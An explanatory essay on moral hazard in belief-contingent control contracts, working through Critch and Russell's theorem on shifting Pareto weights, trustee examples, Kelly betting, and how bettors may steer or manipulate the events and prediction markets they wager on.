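# Moral hazard when bettors can influence the outcomes they wager on

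## What a bet over control is, and why it invites interference

A bet is an agreement whose payoff depends on the outcome of an uncertain event. Many bets concern events the bettors cannot influence, such as tomorrow's weather or a coin toss, but some concern events they can. A boxer can bet on his own fight, and an engineer can bet on the release date of the software she is writing. Such bettors can win either by predicting the outcome correctly or by changing it to match their bet. Economists call the incentive to change the outcome moral hazard, a term they took from insurance.

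The stake in a bet can be control instead of money. Two founders who disagree about where their market is heading could agree that whoever turns out to be right will run the company. A *belief-contingent contract* is an agreement whose terms depend on a future observation to which the parties assign different probabilities. When the stake is decision power over shared resources, the agreement is a *control contract*. Who wins depends on whether a specified event, the *settling event*, occurs.

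### How both parties can expect to gain

Two people can both expect to profit from a bet that creates no wealth, because their beliefs about the odds differ. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who might bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even though neither would do anything differently on learning the answer.

Critch and Russell then replace the money with a cake, which a robot will divide. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both dislike risk and would choose half the cake over a coin toss for all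 of it, which is worth only 15 to each. But they disagree about the color strongly enough that both prefer the bet to an even split.

Alice and Bob are rivals for the cake, but people who want the same thing can also have something to bet about. Suppose two hypothetical trustees, Ana and Ben, manage a joint fund. Both want to do as much good as possible for the people the fund serves, and neither minds who gets the credit, but they disagree about how to do it. Each thinks the whole fund would do 100 units of good under their own control and 60 under the other's.

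If they split the fund evenly, and half the fund does half the good, Ana expects 50 units from her half and 30 from Ben's, 80 in all. Ben expects 80 by the same sum. Now take a settling event that has nothing to do with which of them spends more wisely. Ana gives it a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.3. They agree that Ana will direct the whole fund if it happens and that Ben will direct it if it does not. Then

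- Ana expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92;
- Ben expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60 = 88.

Both prefer the bet to the split, and for the sake of the same beneficiaries. This requires them to disagree both about the event and about who would spend better. If Ana and Ben differed about the event but thought each other equally good at spending, control would be worth nothing to either of them, so there would be no stake. A side bet in cash would interest them only because of what the winner would do with the cash, which is again a matter of control.

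Ana and Ben can both expect to gain from a bet even when their probabilities are on the same side of one half. If Ben gave the event 0.6, he would refuse to stake the whole fund, because he would expect only 76. But both would accept a bet in which Ana directs 70% of the fund if the event happens and none of it otherwise, with Ben directing the rest. Ana would then expect 82.4 and Ben 83.2. When they disagree less, they have less to gain and must choose the terms more carefully.

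Each trustee expects the bet to produce gains, but their expectations rest on beliefs that cannot both be right. An observer who agrees with Ana that she is the better spender, and with Ben that the event has a probability of only 0.3, would value the bet at 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 units, less than the even split. An observer who thinks the trustees are equally good spenders would see no gain for the beneficiaries. The bet reliably gives the trustees an arrangement they will both sign, which is valuable when they would otherwise quarrel, but their agreement does not mean that the bet does more good.

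Ana and Ben could try to talk until they agree. Robert Aumann's agreement theorem implies that they should agree if they started from the same prior probabilities and each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Critch and Russell therefore assume that the parties started from different priors and have reached a persistent disagreement, in which each knows what the other believes and neither wishes to revise further. This is a strong assumption, because somebody's eagerness to bet is itself evidence. When Ana presses for a particular settling event, Ben should ask what she knows about it and what she plans to do about it.

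### The comparison with a fight

People who cannot agree on a contract may go to court or race each other instead of settling for an even split. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a winner-takes-all contest between two camps with different values, each with a 50% chance of victory. One wants to leave wild ecosystems alone, and the other wants to intervene in them to reduce animal suffering. Ana and Ben can end up in the same kind of contest without differing in their values. Suppose a lawsuit over the fund costs a tenth of it and gives each trustee an even chance of winning the rest. Each then expects 0.9 × 80 = 72, compared with 80 from the split and roughly 90 from the bet.

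Overconfidence makes suing look more attractive, but seldom more attractive than betting. Even if Ana were certain of winning in court, she would expect only 90 units, compared with 92 from the bet. Ben would prefer suing only if he put his chances in court above about 94%.

This is why the subject matters for conflict between states as well as between trustees. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations, "allies or adversaries", deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If joint ownership is not attractive enough to both, they will build separate systems and compete, leaving each less time to make its system safe. A contract is easier to accept when each side expects its own beliefs to prove correct than when one side must concede that it is wrong.

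### Moral hazard

Moral hazard arises after the parties have signed a contract, as insurance shows. Suppose that new wiring costs a homeowner $200 and lowers her expected losses from fire by $500. Without insurance, she has the work done. With a policy that covers 80% of any loss, she still pays the whole $200 but keeps only $100 of the saving, so she leaves the old wiring in place. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, explain that the insured person bears all the costs of precaution and gets only some of the benefits. An insurer can specify the number of fire extinguishers in the policy, but not how closely somebody watches the stove.

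*Moral hazard* is the incentive a contract gives a party to act differently, at others' expense, because of what the contract pays. Ordinary insurance gives a homeowner a reason to be careless, but the homeowner still loses something in a fire and would rather not have one. A bettor has no such loss to offset the winnings, so a bet is closer to a policy that pays more than the house is worth. Ana is 40 units better off, by her own reckoning, if the settling event happens, so she has a reason to bring it about, and Ben has a reason to prevent it.

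Sharing a goal does not protect Ana and Ben from moral hazard, because their beliefs differ. Parra and Winter remark in a footnote that in an ideal marriage, where each partner counts the other's costs as their own, "Love solves the moral hazard problem." Ana and Ben seem to meet that condition, since they care about the same beneficiaries to the same degree. But Ana sincerely thinks the beneficiaries are better off if she wins, so she sees nudging the event along as serving their common cause, while Ben just as sincerely thinks it harms that cause. If anything, an impartial bettor is more worrying than a selfish one. A selfish bettor may at least feel guilty about interfering, whereas Ana could come to regard it as her duty.

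*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who bet on whether their firm will finish a project on time and who can also affect whether it does. Optimists bet on success and then try to help the project along, while pessimists bet on failure and try to hold it back. Some of this effort cancels out and is wasted. The two sides usually don't cancel completely, so a market the firm opened to learn about the project also changes the project's chances. Some of the interference is welcome because the firm wants the project finished, but interference with other bets may have no such benefit.

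### Steering and what it is easily confused with

*Steering*, which economists call outcome manipulation, means acting to change the probability of the event that settles the bet. The pessimist who delays the project is steering, and so is a politician who bets that he will not stand for office and then stays out of the race. The National Law Review reports a 2026 case in which a candidate for governor of California placed two trades on his own candidacy at Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events, and promoted them on social media. Kalshi suspended him for five years and fined him $2,246.36. Its rule forbids trading in a contract when the trader has direct or indirect influence over the outcome, so he violated it by taking the position, whether or not he used his influence.

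*Price manipulation* is trading to move a market's price rather than interfering with the event itself. People usually do it because others will act on that price. For example, a campaign might buy contracts on its own candidate so that donors think the race is winnable. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a field experiment that randomly shocked prices in 817 markets and recorded them every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more volume and an outside source of probabilities were harder to move. Ana and Ben's private contract has no market price, so this problem affects them only if they tie its terms to one.

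*Settlement manipulation* means changing the measurement or ruling that settles a bet. If Ana persuades the certifying official to certify the event when it has not happened, she wins without changing the event. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found large-scale settlement manipulation on Polymarket, a prediction market that offered a contract on whether Bitcoin's price would rise over a five-minute window. A holder could tip the result by trading Bitcoin in the last seconds. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the ten seconds before each close, and part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds afterward. In the windows with the most suspicious trading, a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance lost 34% of the time when late trading pushed the price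 against it, compared with 1% for such a side in normal windows.

This case is closer to settlement manipulation than to steering, because the push disturbed a reading for a few seconds and gave no information about what Bitcoin was worth. There is some case for calling it steering, since the contract was about the price and the traders moved the price. Whenever a contract settles on whether a number crosses a line at a given moment, the two are hard to tell apart, and the drafter has to guard against both.

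Trading on inside information differs from all of these because the trader doesn't change the event or its measurement, and he affects the price others rely on only by revealing what he knows. If Ben has already seen the draft of a court ruling when he agrees to bet on it with Ana, his knowledge puts her at a disadvantage, but he has done nothing to influence the court. Parra and Winter make a corresponding distinction in insurance between hidden information, which exists before the parties sign, and the hidden actions that make up moral hazard, which come afterward. Dai and colleagues used a related distinction to interpret their data. A price that moves on real news stays at its new level, but the Bitcoin price bounced back.

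In practice, the same person often has both knowledge of the outcome and influence over it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who may know better than the public how a key vote will go and may also be able to sway it. Chakraborty and Das add that a trader's informational edge sometimes comes from the ability to influence the outcome. A simple ban is therefore awkward, because excluding everyone who could influence the outcome may also exclude the people who know most about it.

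### The assumption that no bettor can touch the event

Most of the theory of betting and forecasting assumes that the people who bet cannot affect what they bet on. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a short 1956 paper on how to pay for forecasts. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote him as assuming that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". They note that most later work on such payments relies on the same assumption, usually without mentioning it.

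In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled asking how to pay a weatherman so that he would report his actual probabilities. The answer was a *proper scoring rule*, a payment formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting the probability he believes. A weatherman meets that condition because he cannot change the weather. If he could make it rain, the formula would stop working, because he could forecast rain with certainty, cause it, and collect the top payment.

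Later in the letter, McCarthy conjectured that when the success of a business depends wholly on one contractor, the only way to make him try as hard as an owner would is to sell him the business. This remedy is unavailable when the outcome depends on several people. He expected, but did not have, theorems showing that there is in general no way for an owner and a contractor to do as well as they would if they were one person. He also suspected that society often works better than the theory would predict, because people like to do what others expect of them.

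Ana and Ben are in that harder position, since either may be able to influence the event and neither can buy the other out. Critch and Russell's theorem, by which control shifts toward the party whose beliefs better predict what happens, does not cover them yet. It describes parties who choose a policy for a jointly owned agent and then leave the agent to carry it out. Critch and Russell acknowledge that in real life the parties usually still live in the world where their agent acts, and they leave that case to future work.

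## Drafting the contract as if the parties could only watch

A theorem about parties who can only watch is still the right place for a drafter to start. The best contract for such parties shows how much they could gain by their own estimates. Every later safeguard, such as a smaller stake or a less interesting event to settle the bet, gives up some of that gain, and the drafter needs to have worked out this contract first to tell how much.

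Many people have written such bets into contracts without calling them bets. *Bargaining Over Bets* describes an optimistic partner who takes a lower salary in return for more stock options, and an optimistic retailer who commits to a large stock at a low price and accepts a high penalty on any units he fails to order. Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to tend toward such bets whenever the parties look for terms that neither can improve without hurting the other. They suggest that stating the bet openly might make these contracts more attractive to both sides.

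### Why fixed weights cannot reproduce the cake bet

A natural way to run something for two owners is to weight each owner's utility and maximize the sum. The economist John Harsanyi established the case for this approach in 1955. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarizes his result, if the individuals and the social planner all maximize expected utility, and the planner respects the individuals' unanimous preferences, then the planner must be a utilitarian, ranking outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities.

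Alice and Bob's robot is a case where this fails. If the robot puts weight r on Alice's utility and 1 − r on Bob's, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and cutting it in half scores 20. So the robot gives Bob the whole cake when r is below 1/3, gives it to Alice when r is above 2/3, and otherwise cuts the cake in half. The color never affects its choice, because neither Alice nor Bob cares about it. Yet the bet on the color was worth 27 to each of them, compared with 20 from sharing.

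When r is exactly 1/3, halving the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could still choose between them based on the color. But Alice then never gets more than half a cake, so she expects at most 20. At r = 2/3, Bob likewise expects at most 20. Critch and Russell go through these cases to prove that every fixed weighting leaves at least one of the two strictly worse off than the bet does.

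### The theorem

The solution is to let the weights change. The theorem concerns two *principals*, the people on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent can be anything that follows a policy, such as a robot or a company. A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. Each principal has their own utilities and probabilities about how the world works. Both know the policy and each other's beliefs.

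A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂, adding up to 1, such that at every point the agent chooses the action x that maximizes

w₁ · P₁(o | do(a)) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂ · P₂(o | do(a)) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x].

Here o stands for the agent's observations so far and a for its past actions. P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability that the first principal gave in advance to seeing o if the agent did a. E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] is the utility the first principal expects, by their own beliefs, if the agent now does x and then carries on with the policy. (The "if" half needs both starting weights to be positive, since an agent that gives somebody no weight may pass up free chances to help them.)

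The agent judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies each principal's weight by the prior probability that principal assigned to what the agent has observed. With equal starting weights and a red cake, Alice's weight is proportional to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores for giving it to Alice and to Bob swap, so the robot carries out the bet.

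The proof needs only elementary geometry and Bayes' rule. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are Alice's expected utility under her own beliefs and Bob's under his. The agent can toss a biased coin at the outset to choose between two policies, so every point on the line between two achievable points is also achievable, and the set of achievable points is convex. Any point on its outer edge, where neither person can gain without the other losing, therefore maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities.

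The weights are fixed, as in Harsanyi's rule, but they apply to expectations that Alice and Bob form before anything has happened. To see what they imply later, we can imagine a hidden coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and the agent's payoff is her utility; otherwise, Bob's beliefs and utility apply. The agent's expected payoff is exactly the weighted sum, so a policy that is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob is also optimal for a single decision-maker who doesn't know how the coin fell. That decision-maker updates by Bayes' rule, so after each observation the probability of Alice's side is proportional to w₁ × P₁(o | do(a)). *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) states the theorem in this form.

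The coin is fictional, and Critch remarks that it mixes "is" and "ought", as if evidence for Alice's beliefs about the world were also evidence that the agent should serve her wishes. Neither party has to believe this for the weights to shift, since the shift comes from the contract both were willing to sign.

If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the common factor cancels and the weights never change. Harsanyi's formula is therefore the special case in which they have nothing to bet on. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) also notes that his theorem fails when people use subjective probabilities. It finds a related problem when principals differ in patience, because their joint objective then has to depend on history as well as the present state.

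Economists had already found the long-run effect in markets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) examines which consumers still have anything to consume in the distant future when consumers disagree about what will happen. In any Pareto optimal allocation, this depends only on their beliefs and how heavily they discount the future.

### One update for the trustees

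Ana gave the settling event a probability of 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.3. If they start with equal weights, one observation changes them as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | New weights, rescaled to add to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | Ana 0.73, Ben 0.27 |
| Event does not happen | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Ana 0.22, Ben 0.78 |

These weights are priorities rather than shares of the fund. Suppose the event has happened and Ana is to direct a share x. Ana values this at 60 + 40x and Ben values it at 100 − 40x. The weighted sum rises with x as long as Ana has the larger weight. The best x is therefore 1, and Ana directs everything even though Ben still has 27% of the weight. If the event does not happen, Ben directs everything. This is the trustees' original bet, so neither can improve on it without making the other worse off. Any starting weight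 for Ana between 27% and 78% produces the same terms.

If each trustee valued control logarithmically, so that every doubling of their share was worth the same to them, each trustee's share would equal their weight. Ana would then direct 73% of the fund if the event happened and 22% if it did not. A drafter has to find out which description fits the parties better, because the same weights lead to a graded contract under this one and an all-or-nothing contract under the other.

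The updates compound with repeated observations. Suppose the trustees bet every year on whether an event will happen, their probabilities stay the same, and each treats the years as independent. Five occurrences in a row multiply Ana's odds by (0.8/0.3)⁵, or about 135, and leave Ben with less than 1% of the weight.

### What remains to be bargained over

The theorem describes a family of contracts, including "do whatever Ana wants". Critch points out that this contract is Pareto optimal, but that nobody would expect two nations to agree to it. The drafter also has to consider what each party can get by walking away.

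In the variant where Ben gives the event a probability of 0.6, equal starting weights still lead to the all-or-nothing bet, which Ben refuses because the even split is worth more to him. If Ana starts with 3/7 of the weight instead, the two have equal weight after the event happens. Every division of the fund between them then gives the same weighted sum, so the theorem does not determine the division. Compared with an even split, Ana gains only if she directs more than 62.5% of the fund after the event, and Ben gains only if she directs less than about 83%. The 70% they considered earlier is one of many figures in this range, and they have to bargain over which to use.

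The weights also depend on the probabilities the parties declare, and a party can gain by declaring one it doesn't believe. Suppose Ana values control logarithmically, the trustees start equal, and Ben declares 0.3. If Ana declares her true 0.8, she will direct 73% of the fund in the outcome she thinks likely and 22% in the other. If she declares 0.65, those shares will be 68% and 33%. By her own beliefs she prefers the second contract, since she gives up little in the likely case and gains a good deal in the unlikely one. In the published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, one reviewer of the 2018 paper was too hopeful in thinking that parties would report honestly because a party does better by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch, by contrast, listed honest reporting as an unsolved problem, and added that parties may exaggerate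 how well they would do without a deal.

### Betting influence

The moving weights have a close parallel in gambling. Under the Kelly criterion, a bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes its expected logarithm, which is also its expected rate of compound growth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that when everyone in a market bets this way and takes the price as given, the price equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. When the market settles, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the market gave it, which is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of weight.

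In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Abram Demski therefore read the theorem as describing a coalition whose members bet their influence as Kelly bettors would. He pictures each bettor putting all their money on a table, split between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Ana, who has half the influence, puts 0.40 on the event and 0.10 against it, while Ben puts 0.15 on it and 0.35 against. If the event happens, they divide all the money in proportion to what each bet on it, so Ana takes 0.40/0.55, the 73% in the table above.

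Demski found this puzzling. According to *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, the best reasons for betting like Kelly assume that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Influence seldom works like that. Ana's weight matters to the trustees only when it crosses 50%, so a rise from 51% to 99% changes nothing. A selfish bettor would ignore bets too small to tip the decision and care a great deal about the rest. Demski concluded that the members' bets make sense if they are altruistic and trade influence by this formula to keep the coalition Pareto optimal.

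A commenter objected that self-interest is enough to explain the bets. The cake example supports this when the value of half a cake varies. From equal starting weights, the robot that sees a red cake gives it all to Alice if half a cake is worth less than 27, and otherwise cuts it. Alice and Bob, each thinking only of themselves before they see the cake, would stop preferring the bet at the same value. On this view, influence is unlike money because the loser does not enjoy whatever he has left. The weight Bob keeps after losing reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to accept in a case he thought unlikely. The objection seems right about the decision to sign, and a reply in the thread conceded that every party would selfishly accept any bet that is a Pareto improvement.

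Other commenters doubted that Kelly was special, since the market clears at the same price if everyone stakes the same fraction of the Kelly amount. The reply in the thread was that this works only for the first round. Winners gain less and losers lose less than Bayes' rule requires, so the coalition makes its next decision with the wrong weights. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who bets a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is λ times her own plus (1 − λ) times the market's. Betting less therefore suits parties who doubt their own judgment, but confident parties who do it give up gains they expected.

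Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that a market of Kelly bettors predicts almost as well as its best member. They score a forecaster by log loss, which is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Over any number of events, the market's total loss exceeds the best member's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that member's starting share of the wealth. For two trustees who start with equal wealth, the excess is at most ln 2, about 0.69. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, but it is less reassuring if that adversary is Ana, because she will gain influence as she makes her own forecasts come true.

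### When the loser finds out

Both parties like the contract when they sign it, but the loser may not like it later. Desai and colleagues placed a simulated agent on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would go as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. In a world without slips, the agent set off toward goal 2 and turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's odds by 1/0.8, so eight of them raised those odds about sixfold. In the slippery world, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell to zero permanently. A party to such a contract should therefore not assign zero probability to anything that could conceivably happen.

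Desai and colleagues then estimated what the losing principal would expect at each step, given their own beliefs. In the world without slips, the second principal's expectations held up until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. They note that a party in that position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The principals were also simulated, so the experiment illustrates the temptation but doesn't measure how often people would give in to it. Critch and Russell's hopes for better negotiations similarly depend on the parties remaining willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets.

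Critch does not recommend the theorem as a rule to follow. In a 2020 podcast interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, he defended Pareto optimality on the grounds that each party has some alternative to signing. If a plan could be better for one party without being worse for the other, that party may walk away needlessly. But the contract that attracts the most signatures does so partly by exploiting people's mistakes, since a party with poor beliefs signs gladly and then loses a little influence with every observation. Critch described this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation and said he had no theorem for striking the balance. He would like the parties to share information so that they start with the same knowledge. He also doubted that people often know exactly what they disagree about, since in his experience longer conversation always uncovers a confusion or a difference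 in information.

One of the 2018 reviewers raised the related objection that people often prefer a fairer deal to a Pareto optimal one that favors the other side.

A bet passes a stricter test than Pareto optimality if both parties would still want it under at least one shared set of beliefs. Alice and Bob's bet fails because Alice prefers it to sharing only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3. Their gains come from disagreement alone. Ana and Ben's bet passes because they want the same thing, so the winnings don't serve only the winner. If both held Ana's beliefs, both would prefer the bet to the even split.

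### Whose actions the formula takes into account

The "do(a)" in the theorem covers the joint agent's own acts. Suppose the robot paints the cake red. Alice and Bob both gave a red cake a probability of 1 if the robot did that, so their weights don't change. If the owners agree about what the agent's actions do, the agent cannot shift influence between them simply by making one owner's prediction come true.

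The model does not treat Alice's acts this way. After signing, she and Bob appear in it only as sets of beliefs and utilities, and anything they do is part of the environment that the agent observes. Suppose Alice buys red dye. If Bob has not thought of this, he still gives red a probability of 10%, and the red cake multiplies Alice's weight relative to his by nine, just as it would if she had known the baker's habits. If Bob foresees the dye, he raises his probability to match hers, and they no longer have anything to bet on.

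Adding the parties' acts to the list of things the agent observes would not repair the theorem. The proof finds the best action for each possible history separately and takes the probability of reaching that history as given. This works when the world depends only on what the agent has already done. But Ana has read the contract, and she responds to what the agent *will* do if the event happens, which is to hand her the fund. Changing that clause changes her behavior, which changes the probability that the clause will apply. Critch gave a related warning that his model's sharp line between the machine and its environment is inappropriate if somebody can copy or simulate the machine. Ana simulates the agent in a mild way when she reads the contract before acting.

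If the trustees can only watch, the drafter can treat 0.8 and 0.3 as facts about what they believe. Once they can influence the outcome, both probabilities depend partly on the terms she drafts.

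## Working out how much each party gains by steering the event

A party gains by steering when the extra chance of winning is worth more to it than the push costs. Winning control is worth 40 units of good to Ana, by her own reckoning. If she can raise the probability of the settling event by 0.1, she gains 0.1 × 40 = 4 units. She will want to steer whenever a push of that size costs the shared goal less than 4. For any party,

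gain from steering = (value of winning − value of losing) × (rise in the chance of winning) − cost of the push.

The *steering threshold* is the cost at which this gain falls to zero.

The calculation should include only the losses that the party cares about. Ana cares about the fund's beneficiaries, so she counts any money and staff time she diverts from them. If steering the event harms strangers, she counts that harm only as much as she cares about it, and a selfish bettor would count it even less. A drafter estimating the threshold therefore has to count only the losses that matter to the person steering the event, which may be far smaller than everyone's losses combined.

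Ana's own probability does not appear in the formula, so a push that adds 0.1 is worth 4 units to her whether she starts from 0.8 or 0.3. Her probability does limit how much she can gain in total, and the less confident party has more to gain by fixing the result. Ana gives herself an 80% chance of winning, so making the event certain would be worth 8 units to her. Ben gives himself 70%, so ruling the event out would be worth 12 units to him.

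Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, call a contract "corruption-prone" if participants can "materially influence" the event that decides its payoff. Based on the threshold, influence could count as material when using it costs less than it brings in. Protecting the settlement from tampering changes neither the cost nor the gain. As *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) points out, a price index that resists manipulation does not reduce the incentive to bribe someone taking part in the event.

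### When both trustees steer

Suppose each trustee can shift the event's probability by 0.1 in their own favor, but doing so reduces the shared goal by 3 units. If both do it, the shifts cancel. Because the trustees care about the same beneficiaries, each also counts the reduction caused by the other as a loss.

| | Ben does not steer | Ben steers |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not steer | Ana 92, Ben 88 | Ana 85, Ben 89 |
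| Ana steers | Ana 93, Ben 81 | Ana 86, Ben 82 |

Ana and Ben each expect 1 unit more if they steer, whatever the other does. So both steer, the event is as likely as before, and the beneficiaries lose 6 units. Ben's gain over the even split falls from 8 to 2, and Ana's from 12 to 6. Both would have preferred that neither steer, but neither gains by holding back alone, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

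The waste can exceed the value of the bet. If each trustee could move the event by 0.15 at a cost of 5, each would still gain by steering, since 0.15 × 40 = 6. Together they would lose 10 units and leave Ben with 78, less than he expects from the even split. If he foresees this, he should refuse to sign. When the cost of a push rises with the square of its size, doubling the stake doubles each push and quadruples the waste, which is one argument for capping stakes.

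So far, both trustees have agreed on how much a push changes the event's probability. People who disagree about an event will usually disagree about that too. One natural assumption is that a push multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If Ana's push takes her own probability from 0.8 to 0.9, it raises her odds from 4 to 9, a factor of 2.25. The same factor takes Ben's probability from 0.3 to 0.49. Ana thinks she has gained 4 units, while Ben thinks she has cost him 7.6 and would pay that much to undo the push. A push that seems small to the party making it can therefore provoke a much larger response.

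### Whether a shared goal removes the motive

Ana and Ben's shared goal gives no protection against manipulation when the event that settles the bet is unrelated to whose spending plan is better, because losing would teach Ana nothing about the plans. But if the event's failure would show that Ben's plan is better, Ana harms the people she wants to help by faking a success. That should restrain her somewhat. The following estimate of how much is derived from the trustees' numbers, not from an experiment.

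Now suppose the trustees settle their bet on a pilot project that tests Ana's method. With the whole fund, the better of the two plans would do 105 units of good and the other would do 55. Each trustee is 90% sure that their own plan is better, so each expects 100 units from their own plan and 60 from the other's, as before. They agree that the pilot has a 0.8625 chance of succeeding if Ana's plan is better and a 0.2375 chance if Ben's is. Ana therefore gives success a probability of 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.3, as before, but their disagreement about the event now comes entirely from their disagreement about the plans.

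If the pilot fails, Ana's confidence in her plan falls from 90% to 62% by Bayes' rule, and she expects it to do only about 12 units more good than Ben's. If the pilot succeeds, Ben's confidence in his plan falls to 71%, and he expects it to do about 21 units more good than Ana's. When Ana turns a failure into a success, she gains control that she values at 12 units, rather than the 40 she would at 90% confidence. Raising the probability of success by 0.1 is therefore worth 1.2 units to her, and lowering it by 0.1 is worth 2.1 to Ben. Neither would give up 3 units to do so.

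The trustees also expect more from the bet itself than they did when the event was uninformative, because the winner is now more likely to be the person with the better plan. Ana's expectation rises from 92 to 97.6 units and Ben's from 88 to 93.6. Using an event that bears on the disagreement therefore makes the contract more valuable to the trustees and reduces what they can gain by steering.

Ana has some reason to steer the event, however, because she would still disagree after losing. She starts with odds of nine to one in favor of her own plan, so a failure changes her mind only if it is more than nine times as likely when Ben's plan is better as when hers is. In the example, it is about five and a half times as likely. If it were more than nine times as likely, she would refuse to fake a success even if faking were free, and would pay something to stop anyone else from doing so.

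But parties who would agree afterward hardly need the contract. If a failed pilot convinced Ana that Ben would do more good with the fund, she would hand it over voluntarily, since they share a goal. A binding contract is most useful when the loser would otherwise refuse to give up control, and a loser who shares the winner's goal refuses only if she still thinks she would do more good herself. The amount by which Ana would still prefer her own plan after losing is both her reason to steer before the result and her reason to break the contract after it, so the hazard arises in the same cases where the contract is useful.

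### Evidence from models of people who share a goal

In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) find a similar pattern in how people share evidence. They model an adviser and a decision-maker who have the same preferences but different priors. The decision-maker picks a number, and each of them loses an amount equal to the square of its distance from the truth. The adviser may find a signal about the truth, which he can hide but cannot falsify. If the signal is imperfect, the two still prefer different numbers after both have seen it, because each combines it with their own prior. The adviser therefore hides signals that would move the decision in what he considers the wrong direction. He has no reason to hide signals if the two share the same prior or the signal is perfect.

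Che and Kartik discuss a variant in which the adviser can also distort the signal at a cost. He distorts it more when the disagreement is larger and when the signal is less precise, just as the trustees have more reason to steer when the pilot provides weaker evidence. *Slow persuasion* (2019) likewise finds that different priors typically create a conflict of interest between people with the same objectives. If a panel's verdict on the pilot settled the bet, Ana would be tempted to hide evidence, because she could leave out the worst results without faking anything.

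Disagreement has a benefit in the same model. An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder to find evidence because he expects it to persuade her. He loses that incentive when he already has the authority to decide. Likewise, Ana has more reason to investigate her plan properly while she still has to persuade Ben than after she has won control.

The political scientist Alexander Hirsch instead connects sabotage with differing goals. In *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve* (2016), he argues that people who oppose a policy in itself have an incentive to wreck its trial, whereas people who only doubt that it will work can learn from the trial. In his formal model in *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (2016), a principal sometimes lets an agent carry out a policy she is sure is wrong, so that its failure will persuade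 him. Similarly, if Ben expects Ana's pilot to fail and expects the failure to convince her, he has little reason to interfere.

That works only if failure persuades the people who favored the plan. Hirsch gives a possible counterexample. Many observers thought that John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had let rebels in his party shut down the government to prove to them that it was futile, but the rebels emerged bolder. Hirsch suggests that Boehner and the rebels may have had different goals, or that the strategy was worth trying but failed. In the pilot example, the goals are identical and the loser is still only partly persuaded. Once control depends on the trial's result, a skeptic like Ben can have a reason to sabotage the trial even though he would be delighted to find that Ana's plan worked.

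Both trustees may also be too hopeful about how the pilot will affect the other. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove that when two people disagree about which of two states is true, but agree about what an experiment shows, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own prior. Before the pilot, Ana is 90% confident in her plan and Ben is 10% confident in it. On average, Ana expects the pilot to raise Ben's confidence to 23%, while Ben expects it to lower Ana's to 72%. Both can therefore sign believing that they will probably win the argument as well as the bet, though only one of them can be right.

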